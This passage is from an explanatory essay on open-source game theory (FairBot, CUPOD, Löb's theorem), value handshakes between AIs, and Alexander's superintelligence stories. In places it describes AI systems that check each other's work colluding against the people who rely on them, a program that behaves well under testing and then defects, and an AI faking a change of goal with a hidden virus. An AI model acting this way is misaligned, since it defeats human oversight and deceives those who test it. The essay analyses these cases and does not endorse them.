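A cruder rule is to cooperate only if the other program's code is identical to your own. If Bill and Rose both submit this program, each gets 3. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program would make both defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs.

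In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Oesterheld stops the endless simulation with randomness. With a small probability, say 10 percent, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average. The last program always cooperates, and every program above it copies that. Someone who submitted a program that always defects would get 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4 instead of 3. In 2025 Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the method to games with three or more players.

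A causal theorist can accept all of this. Rose's choice of program affects what Bill's program does, because Bill's program reads hers. She also considers what would happen if she and Bill acted differently, as Binmore requires, and finds that she would do worse. So program equilibrium makes cooperation rational by changing the game. It does not show that Hofstadter's friends, who could not read one another's minds, should have cooperated.

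### A proof that both cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of simulations. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because any program can be coded as a number.

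For any statement P, □P means "there is a proof of P in Peano arithmetic". This is a different claim from P, since a statement can be true without having such a proof.

They rely on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove a claim of the form "if there is a proof of P, then P", or □P → P, only when it can also prove P itself, even though anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes this claim for every P. For example, it cannot prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" unless it can prove that 0 = 1.

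His argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that the system proves □P → P, and let S be the sentence "If there is a proof of S, then P."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Then the system can prove that P follows if S has a proof. It can also check the proof of S, and so prove that S has one. Putting these together, it can prove P.
2. By assumption, if there is a proof of P, then P.
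3. So if there is a proof of S, then P. But this is what S says, so we have just proved S.
4. The system can carry out these steps itself, so there is a proof of S, and P follows.

Now suppose that Bill and Rose both submit FairBots, perhaps with different wording. Let A be the statement that Bill's program cooperates and B the statement that Rose's does. From the code, we know that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, where ↔ means "if and only if". The proof then has five lines (∧ means "and"):

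1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If there is a proof of each statement, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate can be turned into a proof that Bill's does and a proof that Rose's does.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □P → P, with "both cooperate" as P, so Löb's theorem gives us P.

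Since this is a proof in Peano arithmetic, each program can find it, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this. FairBot is also safe to submit. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will, so if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, nobody can get 5 by defecting against it. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium.

Mutual defection is also a fixed point of "cooperate if the other does", because that rule amounts to A ↔ B, which holds if both statements are true or both are false. FairBot's rule excludes mutual defection because it has □ in it. If both FairBots defected, there would be no proof that either cooperates, but the five lines above are such a proof. Barasz and colleagues cite a general theorem that conditions of this kind, in which every mention of an action comes inside a □, have only one solution. So logic determines the fixed point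 in this case, but only after someone has chosen to write programs that act on proofs of cooperation.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. Binmore wrote in 1987 that rational players should be able to exploit opponents who play badly. Barasz and colleagues agree, and offer a program called PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects before cooperating. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits programs that always cooperate.

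Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators by pointing out that many things could count as such cooperators. A cold virus "cooperates" with you by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks they should infect their friends in return. PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. No program could be, because someone could always write an opponent that punishes whatever it does.

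### Giving the benefit of the doubt

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. A program with the opposite default cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this program CUPOD and shows that it defects against itself.

The reason is again Löb's theorem. Let D be the statement that CUPOD defects against its copy. If there is a proof of D, CUPOD finds it and defects, so □D → D. Löb's theorem then gives D. Each copy would cooperate if it found no proof that the other defects, but each finds such a proof, and the proof is correct because both act on it.

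The programs of Critch and colleagues are more realistic than FairBot in that they search only proofs up to a certain length. A version of Löb's theorem for limited searches shows that the results still hold if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low, a program may fail to prove even obvious facts. For example, if CUPOD searches only proofs of up to ten characters, it cannot prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

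With high limits and the cap payoffs, the programs do as follows:

| | Against itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| CUPOD | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a FairBot with limited search would do against its copy. After a few minutes' discussion, about 95 percent wrongly guessed that it would defect after running out of proofs to search.

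Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to be sure it will defect. If they opened their records to each other, each might confidently and correctly predict that the other would defect. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to change their policies before opening their records, so that each cooperates once it knows the other will. This is an argument by analogy, since a firm's managers do not search for proofs in arithmetic.

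The results do not require the programs to be certain. In one variation, a program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When q is 90 percent, two copies of this program both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time.

Critch and colleagues guessed that CUPOD would cooperate with the limited FairBot and that FairBot would defect, but they could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for one proof system, and a computer has checked the proof. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged. In the chosen proof system, exchanging the two words turns any proof into another of the same length, so the programs must take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot,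 CUPOD must be the one that cooperates, which gives FairBot 5 and CUPOD 0.

### Which equilibrium do programs reach?

Bill and Rose could both submit FairBots, but they could also both submit programs that always defect. Mutual defection is a program equilibrium too, because neither player would gain by changing programs alone. Letting the programs read each other's code makes cooperation a possible equilibrium, but it doesn't explain why the players would reach that equilibrium instead of mutual defection.

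Duclaux and colleagues examined this with a set of eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and each get 2, and in the second, both always defect and each get 0. In the third, each player picks at random among three programs, both cooperate about 61 percent of the time, and each gets 1.5 on average. Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives FairBot a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

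They then simulated populations in which programs became more common if they earned more than the average. With the original eight programs, every population they sampled ended up fully cooperative, and with a set of ten, 97.5 percent did. The results of some pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. If the answer is the opposite of the one they assumed, the figure for the original eight programs is 95.9 percent. These results favour cooperation fairly strongly, but they cover only a few hand-picked programs. The populations also started as random mixtures of all the programs, and one made up entirely of defectors would have stayed that way.

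Cooperation also benefits only the players. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. If those systems cooperated in the game's sense, they would be colluding against the people who rely on the checks.

### What the agents need to know

In most real cases, neither agent has complete information about the other. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a signal that only partly identified its opponent. A program cooperated if the signal made it probable enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80 percent and the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When the signal removed 48 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty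 cooperated fully only when the signal identified the opponent exactly.

The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what their program will do without changing what the other side sees, program equilibria in which neither player randomises produce only the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Suppose Rose can test Bill's program on a list of sample opponents before the game. If Bill can tell the tests from the real game, he can submit a program that cooperates in every test and then defects against her, so even a long list of tests would not show her how it will act in the real game.

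So the agents need either source code they can read and trust, or models of each other accurate enough to reveal any change in what the other will do. Humans have neither. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They think our ability to read each other is only very slightly analogous to exchanging source code, and that the results would not apply straightforwardly even to governments and companies.

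Agents also need enough computing power to use what they read. The simplest way to search for a proof is to try every string of characters in turn. With 50 different characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and a useful proof would be much longer. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem. Two programs that began with the standard proof of mutual cooperation would find it in a fraction of a second. But their designers would need to know in advance what to look for, and the right proof depends on the details of both programs.

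*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* replaces proofs with a faster method, using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately. This avoids the proof search but loses FairBot's guarantee, since an opponent could write code that looks cooperative to the model but isn't.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that looks for proofs can cooperate with one that uses randomised simulation, and that the two still form an equilibrium. The designers therefore don't need to agree on a method in advance, whereas they would if their programs cooperated only with identical code.

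They may still need to agree on what counts as cooperation. Bill and Rose can cooperate only by swapping caps. If they had to divide $100, and would get nothing unless they agreed, then 50–50, 60–40 and 90–10 splits could all be equilibria. Barasz and colleagues admit that programs like FairBot give no insight into how to choose among such outcomes. Bill's program might look for a proof that Rose's will accept 60–40, while hers looks for a proof that his will accept 40–60. Both searches could fail, leaving them with nothing, even though each program was written to cooperate and could read all of the other's code.

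## Value handshakes

Agents with different goals might agree on a value handshake, in which they all adopt one compromise goal instead of fighting or bargaining over each gain separately. They may rewrite themselves to pursue that goal, or build a successor that does. The blogger Scott Alexander described the idea in a short story and later in an essay.

### Paperclips and thumbtacks

In *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay published on April Fools' Day 2018, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet midway, both know that the paperclip maker would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war and the thumbtack maker 40 percent.

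War has obvious drawbacks. The loser might be wiped out, both sides would spend resources on weapons, and even the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party. A desperate loser might also wreck whatever they were fighting over. Alexander adds that if both AIs could predict who would win, and how, there would be little point in fighting. (In that case, though, they would have no 60–40 odds to bargain over, and the weaker one could offer only to save the stronger one the cost of beating it.)

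The two agents could divide the universe by treaty. Alexander thinks they would do better to merge into one agent that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged agent could put every resource to its best use without trading, and it would present a united front to outsiders.

Suppose they compete for 100 units of resources. Half of these yield 2 clips or 1 tack each, and the other half yield 1 clip or 2 tacks each. A war would destroy 20 percent of everything, and each AI cares only about the expected number of its own product.

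- **War.** The winner turns what is left into 0.8 × (50 × 2 + 50 × 1) = 120 items of its own kind. The expected totals are 0.6 × 120 = 72 clips and 0.4 × 120 = 48 tacks.
- **Treaty.** If they split each kind of resource 60–40, the clip maker gets 30 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 90 clips and the tack maker gets 20 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 60 tacks.
- **Handshake.** The merged agent maximises 0.6 × clips + 0.4 × tacks. A unit of the first kind is worth 1.2 as clips and 0.4 as a tack, so it becomes clips. A unit of the second kind is worth 0.6 as a clip and 0.8 as tacks, so it becomes tacks. The totals are 100 clips and 100 tacks.

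Both AIs do better with the handshake than with the treaty, but they could have got the same result by signing the treaty and then trading. If the clip maker swapped its 30 units of the second kind for the tack maker's 20 units of the first, they would end up with the same 100 clips and 100 tacks. The clip maker might even have got better terms. If it had given up only 20 units of the second kind in that trade, it would have made 110 clips and the tack maker 80 tacks.

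So the case for merging depends on the drawbacks of trade. Wei Dai had made this case on a mailing list ten years earlier, in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but then have to make sure that their managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought that AIs could avoid this last problem by building a new AI whose goals are the ones they agreed on.

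### Weights and shares

Now suppose every unit yields one clip or one tack. The merged agent values each unit at 0.6 as a clip and 0.4 as a tack, so it makes 100 clips and no tacks. The tack maker would expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 tacks from a war, so it refuses to merge.

A weight of 0.4 only helps set the rate at which the merged agent exchanges one product for the other, and is not a 40 percent share. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent gives up a clip only if it can get more than 1.5 tacks for it. In the first example, the agent could get 2 tacks for a clip from half of the units, and in the second, from none of them.

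Even in the first example, the tack maker was lucky that the odds weren't further against it. Any weight on clips between 1/3 and 2/3 would have produced 100 of each. But if the odds of victory had been 70–30 and the weights had matched them, a unit of the second kind would have been worth 0.7 as a clip and 0.6 as tacks, so the merged agent would have made 150 clips and no tacks.

The weights also mean nothing until the parties agree on a scale. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the tack maker's preferences are the same whether it scores a tack as 1 or 10. But if it uses 10, the merged agent values a tack at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and a clip at 0.6, so it makes only tacks. One of several reasonable conventions is to score each AI's best possible outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. This convention would not help the tack maker in the second example, because the most clips anyone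 could make there is the same as the most tacks.

### Terms that both sides can accept

Bargaining theory starts from what each side would get if the talks failed. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. When every unit yields one clip or one tack, the fallback is a war worth 48 clips and 32 tacks. The AIs therefore maximise (c − 48)(t − 32), where c is the number of clips, t is the number of tacks and c + t = 100. Each AI gains 10, which gives 58 clips and 42 tacks.

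Nash's solution does not depend on the scale each agent uses to score outcomes. If the tack maker scores each tack as 10 points, every product is ten times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product. In the first example, where the two kinds of resource differ, Nash's solution again gives 100 clips and 100 tacks.

It does depend on how destructive the war would be:

| Share destroyed by war | Expected result of war | Nash's solution |
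|---|---|---|
| None | 60 clips, 40 tacks | 60 clips, 40 tacks |
| 20 percent | 48 clips, 32 tacks | 58 clips, 42 tacks |
| 99 percent | 0.6 clips, 0.4 tacks | 50.1 clips, 49.9 tacks |

The more destructive the war, the closer the weaker party gets to an equal share. Luke Perrin, commenting on Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, reached a similar conclusion by considering weapons. If each AI could easily ruin 99 percent of the other's star systems, he expected them to share everything equally. If the weaker one could wreck only its own systems, the stronger one could probably extort some of them. If neither could destroy resources quickly, the weaker one might as well enjoy what it had until the other arrived. An AI can therefore improve its terms by building weapons that it would hate to use, which makes it hard to distinguish bargaining from extortion.

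Suppose the AIs agree on 58 clips and 42 tacks. No weighted sum of their goals will make the merged agent produce this mix. If the weights differ, the agent makes only the item with the higher weight. If they are equal, every split scores the same. The AIs would have to write the split into the agent's instructions as a tie-breaker, or change the goals slightly so that each extra item counts for a little less than the one before.

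Dai noticed a related problem within two months of proposing mergers. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe to become paperclips, and the other wants at least 60 percent to become staples. Neither cares about anything short of its target. A merged agent that added the two goals would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to each of its two possible results, so Dai concluded that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one. They could avoid this by tossing the coin first and then building an agent that wanted only what the winner wanted, as long as the loser could not back out.

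These difficulties are smaller if the AIs' goals have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra clip or tack matters less than the last. Suppose each AI values its items at the logarithm of their number. The merged agent then maximises 0.6 ln(c) + 0.4 ln(t). The maximum is where 0.6/c = 0.4/t, which gives 60 clips and 40 tacks, so in this special case the weights equal the shares. If the value is the square root instead, the same weights give about 69 clips and 31 tacks.

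### Would they rather gamble?

A reader called aphyer objected that Alexander's AIs seem to have little reason to negotiate unless they get diminishing returns. A paperclip maker with a linear goal, meaning that every clip counts the same, would rather have a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe than be certain of half.

This is right, but such an AI need not prefer war. If every unit yields one item and a war would destroy nothing, a linear clip maker will accept no fewer than 60 clips, and a linear tack maker no fewer than 40 tacks. These minimums add up to 100, so neither can gain from a deal. If a war would destroy 20 percent, the minimums fall to 48 and 32, leaving 20 units to share.

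Diminishing returns make the gain much larger. If value is the square root of the number of items, a 60 percent chance of 80 clips is worth as much as 28.8 clips for certain, and a 40 percent chance of 80 tacks is worth as much as 12.8 tacks. The AIs then have 58.4 units to share instead of 20.

Linear AIs could also draw lots at 60–40 odds instead of fighting a war, with the winner taking everything. The expected totals would be 60 clips and 40 tacks, which both prefer to fighting. But they would need some way to bind the loser to the result. If the clip maker could attack after losing the draw, the tack maker would have to win both the draw and the war, which has a probability of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent.

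### When the parties have different beliefs

Dai's second example shows what can go wrong when the AIs disagree about the odds. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and a dollar at 2 units, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each will try its own guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance. It would value an attempt at only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 and try neither, so the AIs refuse to merge.

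In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a merged agent should do instead. Two players build a machine to act for them both. They have different goals, and their beliefs still differ after each has taken the other's into account. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

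Critch proves that such a machine must start with some pair of weights, w₁ and w₂, and at each step choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here, P₁ is the probability, under player 1's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given what it has done. E₁ is the utility that player 1 would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the same for player 2. The machine therefore judges each player's interests by that player's own beliefs instead of averaging the two players' beliefs. It also shifts weight towards the player whose beliefs better predicted what it has seen. If the players have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights never change. The rule is then a formula that the economist John Harsanyi recommended for combining people's interests.

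Critch illustrates the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Their robot will see the cake as either red or green. Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake in half would give them 20 each.

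The formula produces this policy if both weights start at 0.5. When the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and sharing it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. A robot whose weights never changed could not do as well for both of them.

Critch describes the policy as a way to settle bets. Each player gives up influence in situations they think are unlikely in exchange for influence in situations they think are likely. But Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the colour. Whatever the robot sees, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30 instead of the 40 they would get from sharing. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average. So although they would both agree to the policy, an onlooker who cared about both might advise against it.

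The weights can also shift quickly. Suppose the clip maker starts with a weight of 0.6, and three unrelated events then occur. The clip maker had given each a 60 percent chance, and the tack maker had given each 90 percent. The weights become 0.6 × 0.6³ = 0.130 and 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.292, a ratio of about 31 to 69. The weight on clips is now below 1/3, so with the two kinds of resource in the first example, the merged agent stops making clips.

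Critch suggests that a person who worked this way might experience the shift as discovering the answer to a moral question. But he stresses that the link between accurate beliefs and the right goals is a fiction that comes from the mathematics. The tack maker's good predictions are no evidence that tacks are worth making.

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. "Serve player 1 and ignore player 2" is a Pareto-optimal policy, though player 2 would never agree to it. Players may also exaggerate what they could get without a deal, or misreport their beliefs. If one has seen things the other has not, they have reason to learn from each other before they bargain. Critch considers having each player state their beliefs as a function of the other's and looking for a fixed point, but there may be several. He also warns that the theorem does not cover machines that others can copy or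 simulate, which might be open to extortion of the kind that arises in Newcomb's problem.

### Trust and verification

An AI has a reason to cheat on a handshake, since it would do best if the other AI adopted the compromise goal and it did not. Dai proposes that the AIs build the new agent together and hand over their resources once both have checked it. He thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. AIs that could not merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue the common goal and have a trusted third party check that they had done so. But once only two groups of AIs were left, there would be no third party to check.

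*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines a case in which a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each rewrite themselves to give half weight to each product. An AI normally has good reason to protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal will do less to achieve the current one. It should change its goal only if it expects the change to lead to more of what it wants now. This is likely only if other agents will treat it better as a result, so they must be able to see at least part of its new goal.

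The paperclip maximiser could do better still by pretending to change. It might really adopt the new goal but hide a virus that would later restore the old one. After the change, it would not want its old goal restored, so it would have to spend resources searching itself for such tricks. The thumbtack maximiser would suspect a trick too, which would make the handshake less valuable to both.

Miller and colleagues also show that a united front has risks. Suppose the two reformed AIs meet a third that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If they fight, they expect the universe to end up with 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. If they give in, they expect no paperclips and 140 thumbtacks. They give each item half weight, so fighting is worth 60 and giving in is worth 70, and they give in. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes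 of goal and ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by ruling out any later change that was bad by the standard of its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser might then have trusted it less, because its old goal would still have determined which changes it could accept.

All of this assumes that the AIs have explicit goals that someone could read and average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* questions this assumption. If an AI has no explicit utility function, merging two AIs may be no easier than merging two people, and reading its source code may be about as useful as studying a person's brain scan. The objection is strong for a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret. Dai's proposal avoids part of it, because the AIs could design the new agent to be easy to inspect. But each AI would still have to work out its own goals and state them accurately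 so that the new agent could share them.

### Surrendering to a simulation

In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which Alexander first published in 2011 under the name Yvain, the AIs make their deal before they meet. An AI called 9-tsiak wakes up 2.3 billion years ago and calculates that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind. Any AI that was even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead and would probably destroy it. 9-tsiak could spend thousands of years building weapons, so that defeating it would use up a lot of the rival's resources, and then negotiate terms of surrender. Rather than wait, it simulates the rival it fears most and bargains with the simulation.

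The simulated rival, Older Brother, is also frightened. When it woke up, it didn't know that it was the oldest, so it too began by planning its surrender. It asks 9-tsiak to imagine two civilisations a thousand light years apart. An AI that wakes up in one cannot tell whether the other has produced an AI in the last thousand years, because the news would not have reached it yet. Each AI would therefore benefit from a rule that the stronger one protects the weaker one's goals when this is not too inconvenient, provided the weaker one would have done the same. Some pairs might follow the rule by leaving the weaker AI alone in its own star system, while others might perform a value handshake and adopt what Alexander calls the "vector average" of their goals.

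Older Brother says that nearly everyone gains from this average, because most goals are not direct opposites. If they were, the average would be useless to the weaker side. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible. A 60–40 average of their goals is 0.6 × clips − 0.4 × clips = 0.2 × clips, so the merged agent would maximize paperclips, just as the first AI did. As with gambling, an AI with linear goals gains nothing from sharing unless sharing avoids losses from war or the merged agent uses resources better.

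The simulation also has to be accurate. 9-tsiak has never observed its rival and does not know who built it or what it wants, so it can only simulate a generic AI that reasons much as 9-tsiak does. It may learn what such AIs would agree to, but an AI that reasoned differently would not be part of the deal. And by the time they met, the real Older Brother would know it was stronger, so it would be tempted to ignore what a frightened copy of itself had promised.

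### Protecting one's own creators

Older Brother also demands that 9-tsiak spare the living civilisation that will one day build Older Brother, since it cannot pursue its goals if it never exists. 9-tsiak refuses, arguing that beings who do not exist have no leverage. Older Brother answers that, if it comes to exist, it will destroy any AI that was not committed to sparing Older Brother's creators in the case where Older Brother didn't exist. 9-tsiak gives in, and also agrees to hide its engineering works from every inhabited system. In the year 2114, a man asks an AI on Earth why no aliens have ever visited, and the AI, though only sixty years old, says that it is the reason.

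A reader called Loquat objected that an AI considering this deal already exists, so nothing it does now could undo its creation. If another AI had destroyed its creators, it would not be there to take revenge. It might therefore do better to make peace with the AIs it meets and conquer any civilisation that has not built one yet. Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous, because an AI that had spent its time conquering other civilisations would probably be bigger than the one threatening it.

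Older Brother replies by mentioning Parfit's hitchhiker, the usual name for the desert rescue, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. Once in town, the passenger could also say that nothing he does now will put him back in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares would still have him pay, because the driver has already acted on a prediction of his choice. Similarly, an AI that reasons at the policy level would act as if its decision could affect whether its creators survived.

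Even an AI that set aside the fact of its own existence would benefit from a policy of sparing the other's creators only if it had diminishing returns to resources or gained something else from the deal. Suppose two civilisations are equally likely to build the first AI, which can either take all 100 units of resources or leave 1 for the other civilisation's AI. If both AIs would take everything, each has a half chance of 100 units and a half chance of never existing. If both would spare the other's creators, each has a half chance of 99 units and a half chance of 1. For linear goals, the average is 50 either way. If value is the square root of the number of units, taking everything is worth 5 on average and sparing is worth about 5.5.

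The hitchhiker's reasoning also depends on a predictor. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* explains that a decision procedure cannot affect anything that happened before something first ran it. In the desert, the driver reads the passenger before the rescue, and in Alexander's story, 9-tsiak runs its simulation before Older Brother's creators have built anything. If 9-tsiak had not run the simulation, or had got it badly wrong, Older Brother's policy would not have protected its creators.

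*You're in Newcomb's Box* tests the reasoning with a simpler case. You may take two boxes that each contain $100, or only the second. You then learn that a god called Prometheus created you because he predicted that you would take only the second box, and that he never created the people he expected to take both. Under policy-level reasoning, you should leave $100 behind, even though you plainly exist. A reader called ArisKatsaris proposed a more extreme version, in which Prometheus created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars, and said that he himself would take the million.

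The essay also suggests that we owe evolution a similar debt and should repay it by having as many children as possible. This is much less convincing, because evolution does not model anyone's decisions, and your ancestors had their children whatever you decide to do. One reader noted that the case is closer to the smoking lesion than to Newcomb's problem.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that even a real link between two decisions can lead to bad advice. He imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. The man also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so the theory tells him to have children. A causal decision theorist in his position would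 not have any, and would have a much better life.

Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. If you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer a dollar, he argues, you should pay, because never having been blackmailed is no longer one of your options. He admits neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, but suggests that an agent could get the benefits of firmness by having different goals. Someone too proud to pay will rarely face blackmail, and needs no new decision theory. An existing AI could give itself such a goal, as Miller and colleagues describe. Older Brother could not do this before it existed, so its creators would have to make it vengeful, and 9-tsiak would have to foresee that they would.

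Older Brother's threat, like Roko's basilisk, would be pointless if AIs reliably ignored it. A milder version of the deal omits the threat. Each AI spares other civilisations because it would have wanted earlier AIs to follow the same rule. But an AI that follows the rule gains nothing if the others do not, and they might settle on a different one. A reader called suntzuanime proposed that an AI should commit itself to killing every younger rival and every civilisation that might build one. If every AI did this, the only survivors would be AIs whose creators had not been found in time, and none of them would have benefited from sparing another AI's creators.

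## The argument from a universal pact to a necessary moral law

The AIs in Scott Alexander's story make their deal before they meet, but in *The Hour I First Believed* he considers AIs that can never meet because they are in different universes. He argues that they would still merge their goals, and that the result would be something very like God. Alexander jokes that April Fools' Day is the right time for an atheist to speculate about God, since he can always say he was kidding. His readers left more than 300 comments, and many of them took the argument seriously and looked for the mistake in it.

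Wei Dai had suggested the central idea earlier, in a passage quoted in Issa Rice's published notes on the essay. Dai asked whether all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, in all possible worlds, should make one global trade and adopt a single compromise between their preferences. He started with two agents who know each other's source code. If they adopt common preferences, they are in effect cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. He then extended this reasoning to two agents in different possible worlds who have each worked out that the other exists, and finally to all such agents. Dai added that the compromise might not amount to maximising expected utility, a difficulty he had also found with merged AIs.

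### The steps of the argument

Alexander's version runs roughly as follows:

1. Every universe that mathematics can describe without contradiction exists.
2. In each universe, life arises and eventually builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which takes control of that universe.
3. Superintelligences cannot affect other universes, but they can work out what is in them, so they can trade by predicting each other.
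4. Merging goals in a value handshake is more efficient than making many separate trades.
5. Joining the resulting pact is always better than staying out, so every sane superintelligence joins.
6. Any member might have been weak, so the members give the goals of the weak as much weight as those of the strong.
7. The pact therefore maximises the total utility of everyone in it, and this is the moral law.
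8. So there is a logically necessary agent that is all-powerful, knows everything and is identical to the moral law.
9. This agent may reward people after they die, so they have reason to obey it now.

The fourth step depends on what agents lose by bargaining, as in the example of the paperclips and thumbtacks. Whether a goal that serves everyone in the pact deserves to be called the moral law is a separate question. The remaining steps are about what exists and what rational agents would do, so we can test them without settling anything about morality.

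### Every possible universe

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that all mathematically coherent universes exist. On this view, a universe is a mathematical object that consists of starting conditions and rules for how they develop. Alexander adds that simpler universes exist "more" than complicated ones. He needs an assumption like this because an agent cannot average over infinitely many universes without weighting them. One common method halves a universe's weight for each extra binary digit needed to write down its rules and starting conditions. A universe that takes ten more digits than ours would then count for about a thousandth as much.

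However, the length of a description depends on the language. Someone could invent a language with a single symbol for a universe's laws, even if we would need thousands of pages to describe them. Two superintelligences with different languages would therefore disagree about which universes matter most, and so about whose goals should count most in the pact, and they would have to settle this without communicating.

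A reader called nestorr objected that bargaining is pointless if everything happens somewhere, because the other party will both keep the deal and break it. One answer is that if agents who reason as you do keep their deals, then deals succeed in universes that carry more of the total weight, even if they fail in a few.

Another reader, Angra Mainyu, asked why anyone should believe in Tegmark's multiverse. Direct evidence for it is hard to imagine, since the other universes have no effect on ours. But much of the argument could work without the multiverse. If our own universe is large enough, it contains many civilisations too far apart to ever exchange signals, and they might have the same reasons to trade.

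### Predicting a mind in another universe

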